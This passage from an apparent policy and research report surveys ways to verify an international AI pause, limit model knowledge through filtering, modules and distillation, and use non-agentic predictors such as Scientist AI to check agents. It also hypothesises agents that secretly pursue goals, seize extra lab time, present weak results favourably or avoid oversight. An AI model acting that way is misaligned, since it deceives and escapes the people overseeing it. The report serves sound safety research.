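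Plan A may become harder to keep over time. Computing power keeps growing during its pause, so a country that secretly resumes development can reach the level where the leader stopped more and more quickly. In the example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing power doubles every six months. The trailing country needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. Each country therefore has to watch the other more closely to deter cheating, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. If both countries carry out verified safety research during the pause, cooperation remains worthwhile for about 26 months. Halving the cost of monitoring instead extends that period to about 32 months.

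Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months. The figures depend on invented national payoffs, so they do not show that the pause would fail, but they add to Forethought's case for limiting new chips as well as software.

### What inspectors could check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that governments may reject an agreement if they can't verify compliance. Some of the methods needed for verification exist, but others are still proposals.

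**Counting chips.** The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as practical to check because it is measurable and few companies have much of it. Inspectors could record each new advanced chip at the few factories that make them. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips.

Existing chips are harder to find, as China's smuggled supply shows. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They reject voluntary registration because each country would assume the other was hiding chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews methods of tracking and inspection, but it covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary graphics cards could also be used to break an agreement.

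**Inspecting data centres.** Inspectors can already enter a data centre and count its machines. It is harder to tell, without seeing commercial or military secrets, whether the machines are training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors ongoing physical access at first, then relying more on tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips once these exist.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes equipment that countries could add to existing data centres. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks engineers and diplomats to point out its mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the scenario's monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. Its author has recommended grants for organisations developing this technology, so he knows the field but may be optimistic about it.

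**Disclosing how companies use their computing power.** Research caps depend on this information, some of which is now public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the filing that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66%. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates a roughly even split between research and serving users in 2025, based on reported figures.

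These disclosures fall far short of what an inspector would need. Anthropic reports its costs in dollars, combines training with internal use, and doesn't explain how it divides its chips between them. A rival government would want current figures by data centre and a way to confirm them. But the filing does show how demanding a strict cap would be. Lifland and colleagues propose reserving 70% of computing power for outside customers, which would require Anthropic to increase those customers' share to more than two and a half times its present level.

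**Finding hidden projects.** *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence work. Some are not ready, and Scher thinks others may prove undesirable. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would be a manageable number for inspectors to watch. Whistleblower schemes need no new technology, though they rely on people being able to report their own government safely.

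Even a very accurate count of chips could miss enough for a secret project. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would let the United States account for at least 98.5% of China's chips. But if China's stock grew roughly 100-fold by 2033, as the plan allows, the missing 1.5% would be one and a half times its entire starting stock. Scher and colleagues argue more generally that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

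### The politics in late 2026

The employees' statement asked for tools to pace automated AI research, not for an immediate slowdown. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, supported it but warned that only an international effort would work and that a badly designed one could make things worse.

US policy since then has relied mostly on companies restraining themselves. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the country would lose its advantage over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, the Associated Press reported. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, neither of which limits the pace of development.

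After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, according to Reuters. China described the dialogue simply as being about AI. The channel could help the two governments avoid misunderstandings, but a verified slowdown would require them to open their data centres to each other.

Newer US measures have been more competitive. The November rule on foreign data centres came while Congress was considering several bills to restrict China's access to chips. In guidance on 1 December, the Commerce Department gave some operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue serving Chinese customers. These measures may lengthen the American lead and so leave more room to slow down, but they may also make China less willing to join an agreement.

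Some Chinese commentators already see the American proposals as containment. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) repeats interviews from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. In one, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. These outlets have a political interest in the argument, but they can point to Amodei's essays, which call for both tighter chip controls and a slowdown.

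Beijing's policy is unsettled. Xi gave his most substantial speech on AI so far at a conference in Shanghai in July and committed China to open-source AI. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* questions whether that commitment will last and whether the government could stop a dangerous model before a company released it. It considers scenarios ranging from almost no control to full nationalisation.

### Why opponents would refuse

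Many opponents of a slowdown fear that it would help an authoritarian government build the most powerful technology first. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Scher and colleagues agree that a US pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. But that estimate is just the present gap, and it ignores the progress Chinese companies would lose if they had nobody to follow. The estimate does support a global agreement over a long national pause.

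Qian doubts that the United States would ever feel far enough ahead to use its lead to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. They often worried about Chinese strengths that would make little difference during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use that power for AI. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. If she is right, tighter controls may only make the government want a larger lead, unless it decides beforehand how much of the lead it is willing to use.

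A joint agreement avoids that problem but creates a dispute over relative power. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A appeals to China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up. Washington would be most likely to reject those terms, while Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better inspections can't settle this disagreement, but a shared fear of losing control of AI might, though only if both governments considered that danger worse than losing their relative position.

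Enforcement would also concentrate power. The MIRI draft requires governments to track chips and monitor both training and researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but they think the alternative is worse, because aligned superintelligence could leave a handful of people in control of an unrivalled technology. Their argument persuades only people who think someone might soon build and control such a system. For anyone who expects slow progress, the surveillance is the larger and more immediate danger. Narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse.

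The governments themselves might also cheat. If American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any efficient new route to superintelligence. One participant in the debate over Plan A pointed out that each could then secretly run such a system on computers the other had not found. Publishing the discovery would remove the two governments' advantage but give the method to everyone else. Scher and colleagues have no complete answer to covert state projects. They expect that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that someone is building superintelligence in secret and the risk of leaving the agreement and building it themselves.

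## Building problem-solvers with limited knowledge and memory

Even if rivals agree to slow down, they will still have powerful AI systems that people want to use. Drexler proposed building problem-solvers with little knowledge outside their speciality and little memory of previous tasks. Such a system might design aircraft better than any person, but with almost no other knowledge of the world, it could hardly form a detailed plan for acting on it.

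His recipe has five steps:

1. A capable AI writes the smallest system that can still learn almost anything. Drexler calls this intelligence distillation.
2. People give copies of the small system general practice in learning, then a focused curriculum in one speciality. They audit the material and control all other information the copies receive, which he calls knowledge metering.
3. A second distillation removes whatever the speciality doesn't need. It can even remove the ability to learn.
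4. Each new task starts from the same saved copy, so nothing carries over from earlier tasks.
5. Engineers join several specialists through narrow interfaces to solve problems that no single specialist could.

### The smallest system that can learn

"Smallest" here refers to description length, the amount of information needed to specify a system completely. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a short description, because one line of instructions can produce them. A thousand random digits usually have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. The minimum description length (MDL) is the length of the shortest complete specification.

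Drexler starts with an operation that a self-improving AI could carry out:

`Improve(base-AI, object-AI, metric(tasks, smarter)) → smarter-AI`

The base-AI does the rewriting, and the object-AI is the system it rewrites. The metric sets the tasks that the new system must perform and the quality to improve, which here is intelligence. For distillation, Drexler changes the quality to compactness:

`Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI`

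The initial AI rewrites a copy of itself, so it is both the rewriter and the starting point. The tasks test how well the new system performs after suitable teaching, so the system can't be made smaller by losing the ability to learn. The result is the most compact such system the initial AI can build with its available resources.

Making a learner as compact as possible should remove most of its knowledge of the world. A vocabulary takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later, so a minimal learner wouldn't include one. It also couldn't work one out, since the words of English or Chinese can't be deduced from logic. The same is true of most of biology, and of chemistry as far as it depends on measured quantities such as the mass of the electron. Drexler expected a minimal learner to keep only knowledge of the kind found in mathematics, logic, statistics, systems science and computer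 science.

Computer science is a less reassuring item on that list than it was in 2015, because models can now attack real networks. A minimal learner would not know the details of any particular program, but it might need little teaching to become good at finding flaws in programs.

Drexler considered the objection that a hostile system might hide plans inside structures that also do useful work. He replied that distillation would build new, compact structures with the same function, so nobody would have to understand the old ones to remove them. But the initial AI does the building, so his reply holds only if, as he assumed, self-improvement arrives before strong agency.

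He also left open how to measure description length. Writing a specification for a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, would be impractical, so he suggested using a high-level programming language with a library of algorithms. Each algorithm used would add only its library number to the description's length. This makes descriptions much shorter, but an opaque algorithm in the library could contain knowledge that isn't counted in the measured length.

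### An engineering request from start to finish

Drexler's main example is an engineering system made of specialists. Suppose a user asks for the lightest bracket that can hold a 20-kilogram pump in a hot engine compartment.

1. A "chat-and-sketch bot" discusses the request with the user and produces annotated diagrams and a table of requirements.
2. A specification generator turns these into a formal physical description, with loads, temperatures and dimensions. If two requirements conflict, an explainer translates the problem back into terms the bot can present to the user.
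3. Design generators propose brackets, sometimes starting from earlier designs in a catalogue.
4. Design evaluators score the proposals, using specialists in physical simulation. The generators and evaluators repeat the cycle until a design is good enough.
5. The explainer and the bot present the design to the user, who may change the request.
6. A curator adds the design to the catalogue if it is new and performs well. It stores a general version, with the load as a variable, so that the design can serve for other pumps.

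| Part | What it knows | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-and-sketch bot | The user's language and preferences, and the terms and diagrams of the field | The ability to design a bracket |
| Specification generator and explainer | How to translate between diagrams and formal physical descriptions | The user's identity and the methods of design |
| Design generators | Shapes, materials and catalogued designs | Human language and the reason for the request |
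| Evaluators and simulators | Physical laws and performance criteria | Human language and the reason for the request |
| Curator | How to judge, index and store designs | The conversation with the user |

The specialists return to their saved state after the job. The system as a whole still improves because the catalogue grows, but it learns only about engineering designs. People can also inspect a catalogue of brackets much more easily than an opaque model.

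The tasks themselves will contain some information about the outside world. For instance, the loads on an aircraft wing depend on gravity and air density. Drexler relied on restarts to stop a specialist from accumulating such clues over thousands of jobs. He admitted that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from informal knowledge of the world.

### Why language models don't fit the recipe

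In 2015, Drexler pointed out that machine learning already separated knowledge from the ability to learn. A compact learning program took in gigabytes of data and produced megabytes of opaque numbers. Training programs are still compact, but on their own they are nothing like the superhuman learner he had in mind. A language model gets its general abilities from training on an enormous range of human writing, and it learns about people, politics and computers from the same text.

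Developers therefore start with nearly everything and try to take dangerous subjects out, whereas Drexler would start with an almost empty system and add approved subjects. If developers overlook a dangerous subject, the model learns it, while Drexler's system would stay ignorant of it.

Drexler later put less weight on limiting what a system knows. *Reframing Superintelligence*, his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, uses language translation as an example of a service that could be both safe and superintelligent. A translation system needs broad knowledge of the world, yet it only translates. *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, written in 2017 from an earlier version of the report, describes his view that a firm focus on one task can support safety even in a system that knows a great deal. This view fits language models better than his 2015 approach does,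 but it leaves open whether such tools can compete with agents.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

The nearest present-day equivalent of an audited curriculum is a filtered training set. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could keep a model ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They compiled a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 research documents. Their strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents and keep those it judged safe. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

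They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. When the test didn't show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the missing biology. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

The filtered models were also hard to retrain. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on material they choose. Earlier safeguards consistently failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of relevant biology. This is still not a large obstacle in absolute terms, since the attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good material would be harder. The research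 dataset they used in the attack came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and it contained only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

Filtering failed when models could get the missing facts during use. In one test, filtered models did well when each question came with the summary of a paper that contained the answer. A model with a search engine could find many such papers by itself. Knowledge metering therefore has to cover everything a model reads while it works, as Drexler intended, as well as its training data.

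Anthropic's first published experiment had a weaker result. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported that filtering reduced a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by 33%. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25%, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The 33% is therefore a loss of 2.9 percentage points from a lead of only 8.7 over guessing. The filter had some effect without harming other abilities, but the unfiltered model knew too little for us to infer much about a highly capable one.

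The same experiment shows how hard it is to audit training material. The most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a large model that followed written instructions about what counts as harmful. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. They suspected that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

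A harmful fact may also take up only a line or two of an otherwise useful document. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English pages that occasionally quoted French, and the model learned basic French from the quotations. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

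When tokens were removed, ordinary training could have matched the largest model's skill at predicting medical text with less than a 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, it would have needed about a 30th. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little ability in biology, the nearest subject that Rathi and Radford wanted to keep. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, but their largest model was still tiny by current standards.

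Companies have started to use filtering. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the company removed hazardous biosecurity material from an open-weight model's training data. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that developers treat filtering as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, then stop working as models get better at using information people give them. The results on larger models don't contradict him, because they measure what a model failed to learn in training, not what it could do if given a textbook.

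Filtering also addresses misuse better than it addresses strong agency, which is Drexler's main concern. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. Instructions for altering a virus are precise facts, but people pursue long-range plans in almost every novel, biography and history book. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage its developers. That might keep a model from learning particular tactics, but the model could probably still plan.

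### Building in parts that developers can remove

A model trained on a filtered dataset has a fixed set of gaps, so a developer who wanted to offer versions with and without virology knowledge would have to train twice. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both versions from a single training run. Their method, GRAM, is closer to Drexler's separate specialists than anything else covered here.

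GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the shared network and the virology module predict the text together. The module always learns from the result, while the shared network learns only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. A developer can later switch the module off, and the rest of the model keeps working.

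The largest test of several realistic subjects used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 16 combinations, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains. Switching off a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did. The knowledge was also about as hard to recover, but the attacker in this test had only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number O'Brien and colleagues used.

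The separation is deliberately incomplete. In the 800-million-parameter model, the shared network learned from half of the sensitive batches, because withholding the rest would have made the model worse at those subjects. In a simpler experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues switched off the module for stories about deadlines. The model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. A model that had never seen those stories did about equally well, at 65%, because most of what helps a model predict them comes from other stories.

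Children's stories overlap with each other more than virology overlaps with web text, so the figure doesn't carry over directly. But it illustrates a problem that Anthropic considers unsolved, which is that some dangerous abilities may be too mixed up with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. The company hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The experiments also measured how well the models predicted text rather than how well they did real work.

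### Removing knowledge by distillation

Drexler's second distillation removes knowledge from a system that already has it. The usual unlearning methods for language models adjust a trained model until it performs badly on a chosen subject. They mostly hide the knowledge, and a little further training brings it back.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) shows that a model can be trained to act as if it lacks knowledge that it still has. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, so its knowledge must have survived. A new model that started with random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean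 about as slowly as the English-only model.

This suggests a practical method in which developers suppress a subject in the usual way, then train a new model to imitate the resulting model. "Distillation" here means this imitation, and the new model need not be smaller. The experiment supports one part of Drexler's reply about hidden structures, since the new network did not pick up knowledge that nobody had located in the old one.

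Training a completely new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

damaged model = (1 − α) × suppressed model + α × β × random noise

The setting α determines how much of the old model disappears, and β sets the strength of the noise. The old model is unchanged if α is 0 and completely gone if both are 1. The damaged model then learns to imitate the suppressed one again. A higher α makes the removal more lasting, but the repair takes more computing power. At its strongest, the method was as robust as perfect filtering and used 60–80% of the computing power. People had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

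Those results come from small models and simple separations, such as English from Korean or addition from multiplication. Lee and colleagues also used the method to remove knowledge related to weapons from Gemma-2-2B, Google's public model. The knowledge became harder to restore, but the model's score on a general test fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to too little repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A company with the full training data could test this explanation.

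### Facts and traits that slip through

A system may infer facts that its developers left out of its training data. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no training document had named it. Auditing the distances one by one would not have revealed the city's identity, because that information was spread across all of them.

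Rathi and Radford's medical experiments offer some newer evidence on how much a model can learn from context. They filtered tokens either by replacing them with a blank or by leaving them visible but preventing the model from learning to predict them. After blanking, an attacker needed about four times as much medical text to restore the model's ability as when the words had stayed visible. Removing the words is therefore considerably safer, though it can't remove clues from the surrounding text.

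Nobody knows how well this would hold for a superhuman learner. Larger models gained less from the leftover text, but these experiments didn't test deliberate attempts to fill the gaps. A system that reasons at length about a subject could combine clues to do so, and Drexler's method would give the material to the best learner ever built. Withholding facts is safer when they are arbitrary, like a vocabulary, than when they follow from principles the system needs for its work.

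Traits can also pass from one model to another through apparently meaningless data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes developed the same obsession. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in some open-weight models.

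This weakens step 2 of the recipe if AI writes the curriculum. An auditor could read every line of the number lists and find nothing wrong. A tendency to deceive might spread in the same way as the harmless fondness for cats.

Two findings suggest that the danger is limited. First, Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models, so a specialist built from scratch should be less exposed than a modified copy of its teacher. This also helps explain how distillation can leave knowledge behind in one experiment and pass on a trait in another. Second, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works. Until someone settles the cause, it is safer to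 use teaching material from people or from an unrelated model.

### Using the parts of the recipe together

Restarting is the easiest step to adopt now. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it forgets each task unless the developer saves notes for it or trains it on the results. But the developer has to control every place where the system could leave information. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they had learned, so wiping each agent's memory would not have been enough.

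Filtering is useful for specialised facts if the developer also controls what the model can look up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only when a trusted customer is using it. Removable modules might serve the same purpose without a database, if they work at full scale. Narrow interfaces suit work that engineers can describe formally, such as designing a circuit or a bracket, but are a poor fit for an office assistant, which has to handle whatever people write.

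None of this produces Drexler's nearly empty superhuman learner, and even if it did, his warning that safe systems can become dangerous in combination would still apply. A theorem prover, a program designer and a translator might each be harmless, but a fourth system that divides a goal into subtasks and assigns them could use all three to pursue a plan. Drexler noted that his engineering system also carries this risk, because working out the means to an end ranges continuously from designing a circuit to planning a strategy. Developers therefore have to test the combined system as well as its parts.

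He also asked which safeguards fail independently and which share a weakness. Suppose each of three safeguards fails against one attack in ten. If the failures are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three, but if a shared weakness makes them all fail against the same attacks, one in ten does.

O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering of training data with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using facts supplied with a question, and filtering made the missing knowledge harder to restore through further training. But every combination failed when an attacker retrained the model and then supplied the facts.

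## Using powerful AI as a tool instead of an agent

Developers can also let an AI system know a great deal but restrict what it does with that knowledge. A tool answers a question or carries out a bounded task for a person and then stops, while an agent pursues a goal through a series of actions it chooses itself. If tools could supply most of the medicines, designs and software that people want from AI, people would give up much less by waiting for safe superintelligent agents.

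*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three parts. Affordances are the actions open to a system, such as sending email or running laboratory equipment. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it. The paper argues that people could lose control of an AI system only if it has all three. Drexler's 2015 recipe mainly limits a system's knowledge, whereas a tool has fewer affordances and no lasting goals.

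### General ability as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler called his version of this idea comprehensive AI services (CAIS). In his model, general intelligence is the ability to supply any service people want, including the development of new services. A company that needs an adviser on Estonian tax law would ask a development service to build one. No single system would have to know everything or keep goals of its own from one task to the next.

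Recursive improvement could work the same way. One service might propose a better training method, another might test it, and engineers would use the result to build the next generation. AI technology would keep improving without any system rewriting itself. Drexler thought people could guide and monitor this work from outside the main research loop without slowing basic research much. He treated real-world uses as a separate problem with different risks.

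He also argued that a general agent would add little value, because AI is useful for the services it performs and a collection of systems could perform the same ones. Separate systems could also compete and check each other's work. He acknowledged that the services might empower malicious people, or help someone build the dangerous agents that his model was meant to make unnecessary.

By 2023, language models had partly changed his view. He had expected specialised systems, but a single general model could translate, write programs and give advice. This weakened his argument that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services. He now thought somebody would probably build such agents, though he still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent was safer or more valuable than an equally capable group of task-focused systems. But if the same models can serve as tools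 or agents, developers won't stick to tools just because they are easier to build.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, proposes a system called Scientist AI. It would explain the world and predict events without trying to change them. In June 2025, he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

Scientist AI has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data, and gives each a probability. Every extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability, but a theory gains probability if it fits the data well. The inference machine answers a question by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by probability. Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network approximates the average.

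An example with invented numbers shows why averaging matters. Two theories might explain the early results of a new antibiotic. The first takes 20 bits to describe and the second takes 23, so the second starts out one-eighth as likely. The data fit the second theory four times better, which leaves the first twice as likely. If the first theory implies a 3% chance of liver damage and the second implies 60%, Scientist AI would report the weighted average of 22%, while a system that adopted the likelier theory would report 3%.

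Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for short theories to also discourage hidden goals. If instructions for pursuing a goal added ten bits to a theory, the theory would be 1,024 times less likely before any data is considered. But this preference applies to the theories, so the neural network that approximates them could still acquire a goal during training.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prevent that through the training data and training signal. They would label most ordinary text as somebody's statement. If a manufacturer writes that its drug is safe, the system learns that the manufacturer wrote this, and has to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. A language model instead learns to continue the text, and so to imitate people with their own goals.

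The training signal also can't depend on what happens after the system gives an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to be right. An AI system rewarded for accurate forecasts about events it can influence would have a similar incentive. Scientist AI would therefore learn only from a fixed set of past data. Its developers could not choose between versions by comparing what happened after people used each version's answers, or train it on what users like, as companies commonly do with chatbots.

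Under certain assumptions, Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

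Those values are invented, and the argument depends on both being small. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a lasting deception would require many false safety judgements that fit together. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training signal rewards harmful consequences. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or several predictors interacting. It also relies on labelling the training text correctly, and the paper gives requirements for that step but no finished method.

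### Using a predictor to check agents

Scientist AI could also check the actions of agents that companies build anyway. Before an agent acts, the checker would estimate the chance that the action breaks at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if that chance was too high.

The predictor would also check its own answers for potential harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would cause harm, so the system withholds the answer. It compares this risk with the risk of harm if it gives no answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the figure would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

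An agent that runs for a long time needs a much stricter limit on the risk from each action. If every action has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, 1,000 actions have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said the system that checks the agent's actions also needs to be at least as smart as the agent. He hoped to demonstrate the method with open-source models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading systems.

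LawZero had not reached that stage by late 2026. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported in July that LawZero had about 40 staff, was seeking federal funding, partly for computing power, and had not decided exactly what to sell. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a checker for other AI systems.

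In late November, LawZero presented three papers on its research page, none of which included a working Scientist AI. One set out the system's 2025 design, another was a non-technical overview, and the third described an experiment in which existing language models detected disturbances to their own internal activity.

The main safety argument may also not apply to the first product. The 2025 plan was to begin by adapting an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people. The proof concerns predictors trained in the new way, so it would not cover an adapted model.

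### Designing a drug in two ways

A team of scientists wants an antibiotic that blocks an enzyme that bacteria need to survive. If they use bounded services, they supply the enzyme's structure and set limits on toxicity. One service proposes molecules, another estimates how toxic they are, and a third suggests experiments. The scientists choose an experiment, run it and add the result to the project's record before making the next request.

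The third service can suggest useful experiments without wanting any particular result. Bengio and colleagues would rank experiments by how much they are likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct. For example, a molecule that kills bacteria might be equally likely to work by blocking the enzyme or by damaging the cell wall. The scientists could test it on bacteria with an altered enzyme. If the bacteria have a 90% chance of surviving under the first theory and 10% under the second, the test should provide about 0.53 of the one bit of information needed to settle the question. An experiment with the same expected result under both theories would provide none.

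An open-ended agent would instead receive a budget, access to a robotic laboratory and the instruction to develop an antibiotic. It could order chemicals, switch to a different enzyme and work for months. Without being asked, it might also try to secure more laboratory time, or present weak results favourably to keep the project going, because both would help it reach its goal.

| | Bounded services | Open-ended agent |
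|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Read the supplied data and return molecules, estimates or suggestions | Spend money, order materials and run experiments |
| Memory | Start each request from a record that the scientists control | Keep its own notes and plans for months |
| Choice of goals | Scientists choose the enzyme, the experiments and when to stop | The agent turns a broad aim into its own smaller goals |

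Some systems fall between these two. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes AI that reasons about a problem over days to months and keeps reviewing its hypotheses as results arrive, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. Such a system has a long memory but cannot run experiments or set its own aims. How long a system works is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

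Human approval adds little time to research when experiments are slow. If an experiment takes three weeks, an hour's discussion beforehand adds about 0.2% to the time. But if a programmer's test takes one minute, an hour's wait makes each attempt take 61 times as long. Tools are therefore most competitive with agents in fields where experiments are slow, such as medicine. They are at a much greater disadvantage in software, which includes much of the work of improving AI.

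### Why agents may win anyway

In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would be more useful than tools because they don't have to wait for a person to carry out each step. He also expected agents to become more intelligent, because an agent's actions can include choosing which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, and it can learn to make these choices better through trial and error.

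Scientist AI partly answers the second point, because it could choose informative experiments without pursuing an outcome in the world. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that its learning methods have worked only on short theories in particular fields, and nobody has shown that they work at the scale of leading AI models. Systems with an explicit world model do very well in games, where people supply the rules, but have generally done worse when they have to learn the rules themselves. Until someone builds a large Scientist AI, the evidence favours Gwern on learning.

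Drexler's reply on usefulness was that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. A manufacturer can take a day to choose its next product and still use AI to design it quickly. This argument is less convincing when an investor wants an agent to earn money unsupervised, or when a company is defending its network against an attack that lasts seconds. Bengio and colleagues accept that people may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue one.

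A good predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. A programmer can ask it what a capable agent would do next to reach some goal, have other software carry out the answer, and include the result in the next question. Bengio and colleagues, who describe this loop, want any such agency to be in ordinary program code that auditors can read, with the predictor checking each step. That is safer than a goal hidden in billions of parameters, but it only works if the operator keeps the checks. Someone who stole the predictor could remove them, so the predictor would also need strong security and legal controls.

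Even a single request for the plan most likely to succeed may require the system to search through possible plans much as an agent would. The best plan might involve gaining money or avoiding oversight, because both help with almost any goal. Bengio and colleagues propose having a second copy of the system assess whether revealing the answer could cause harm.

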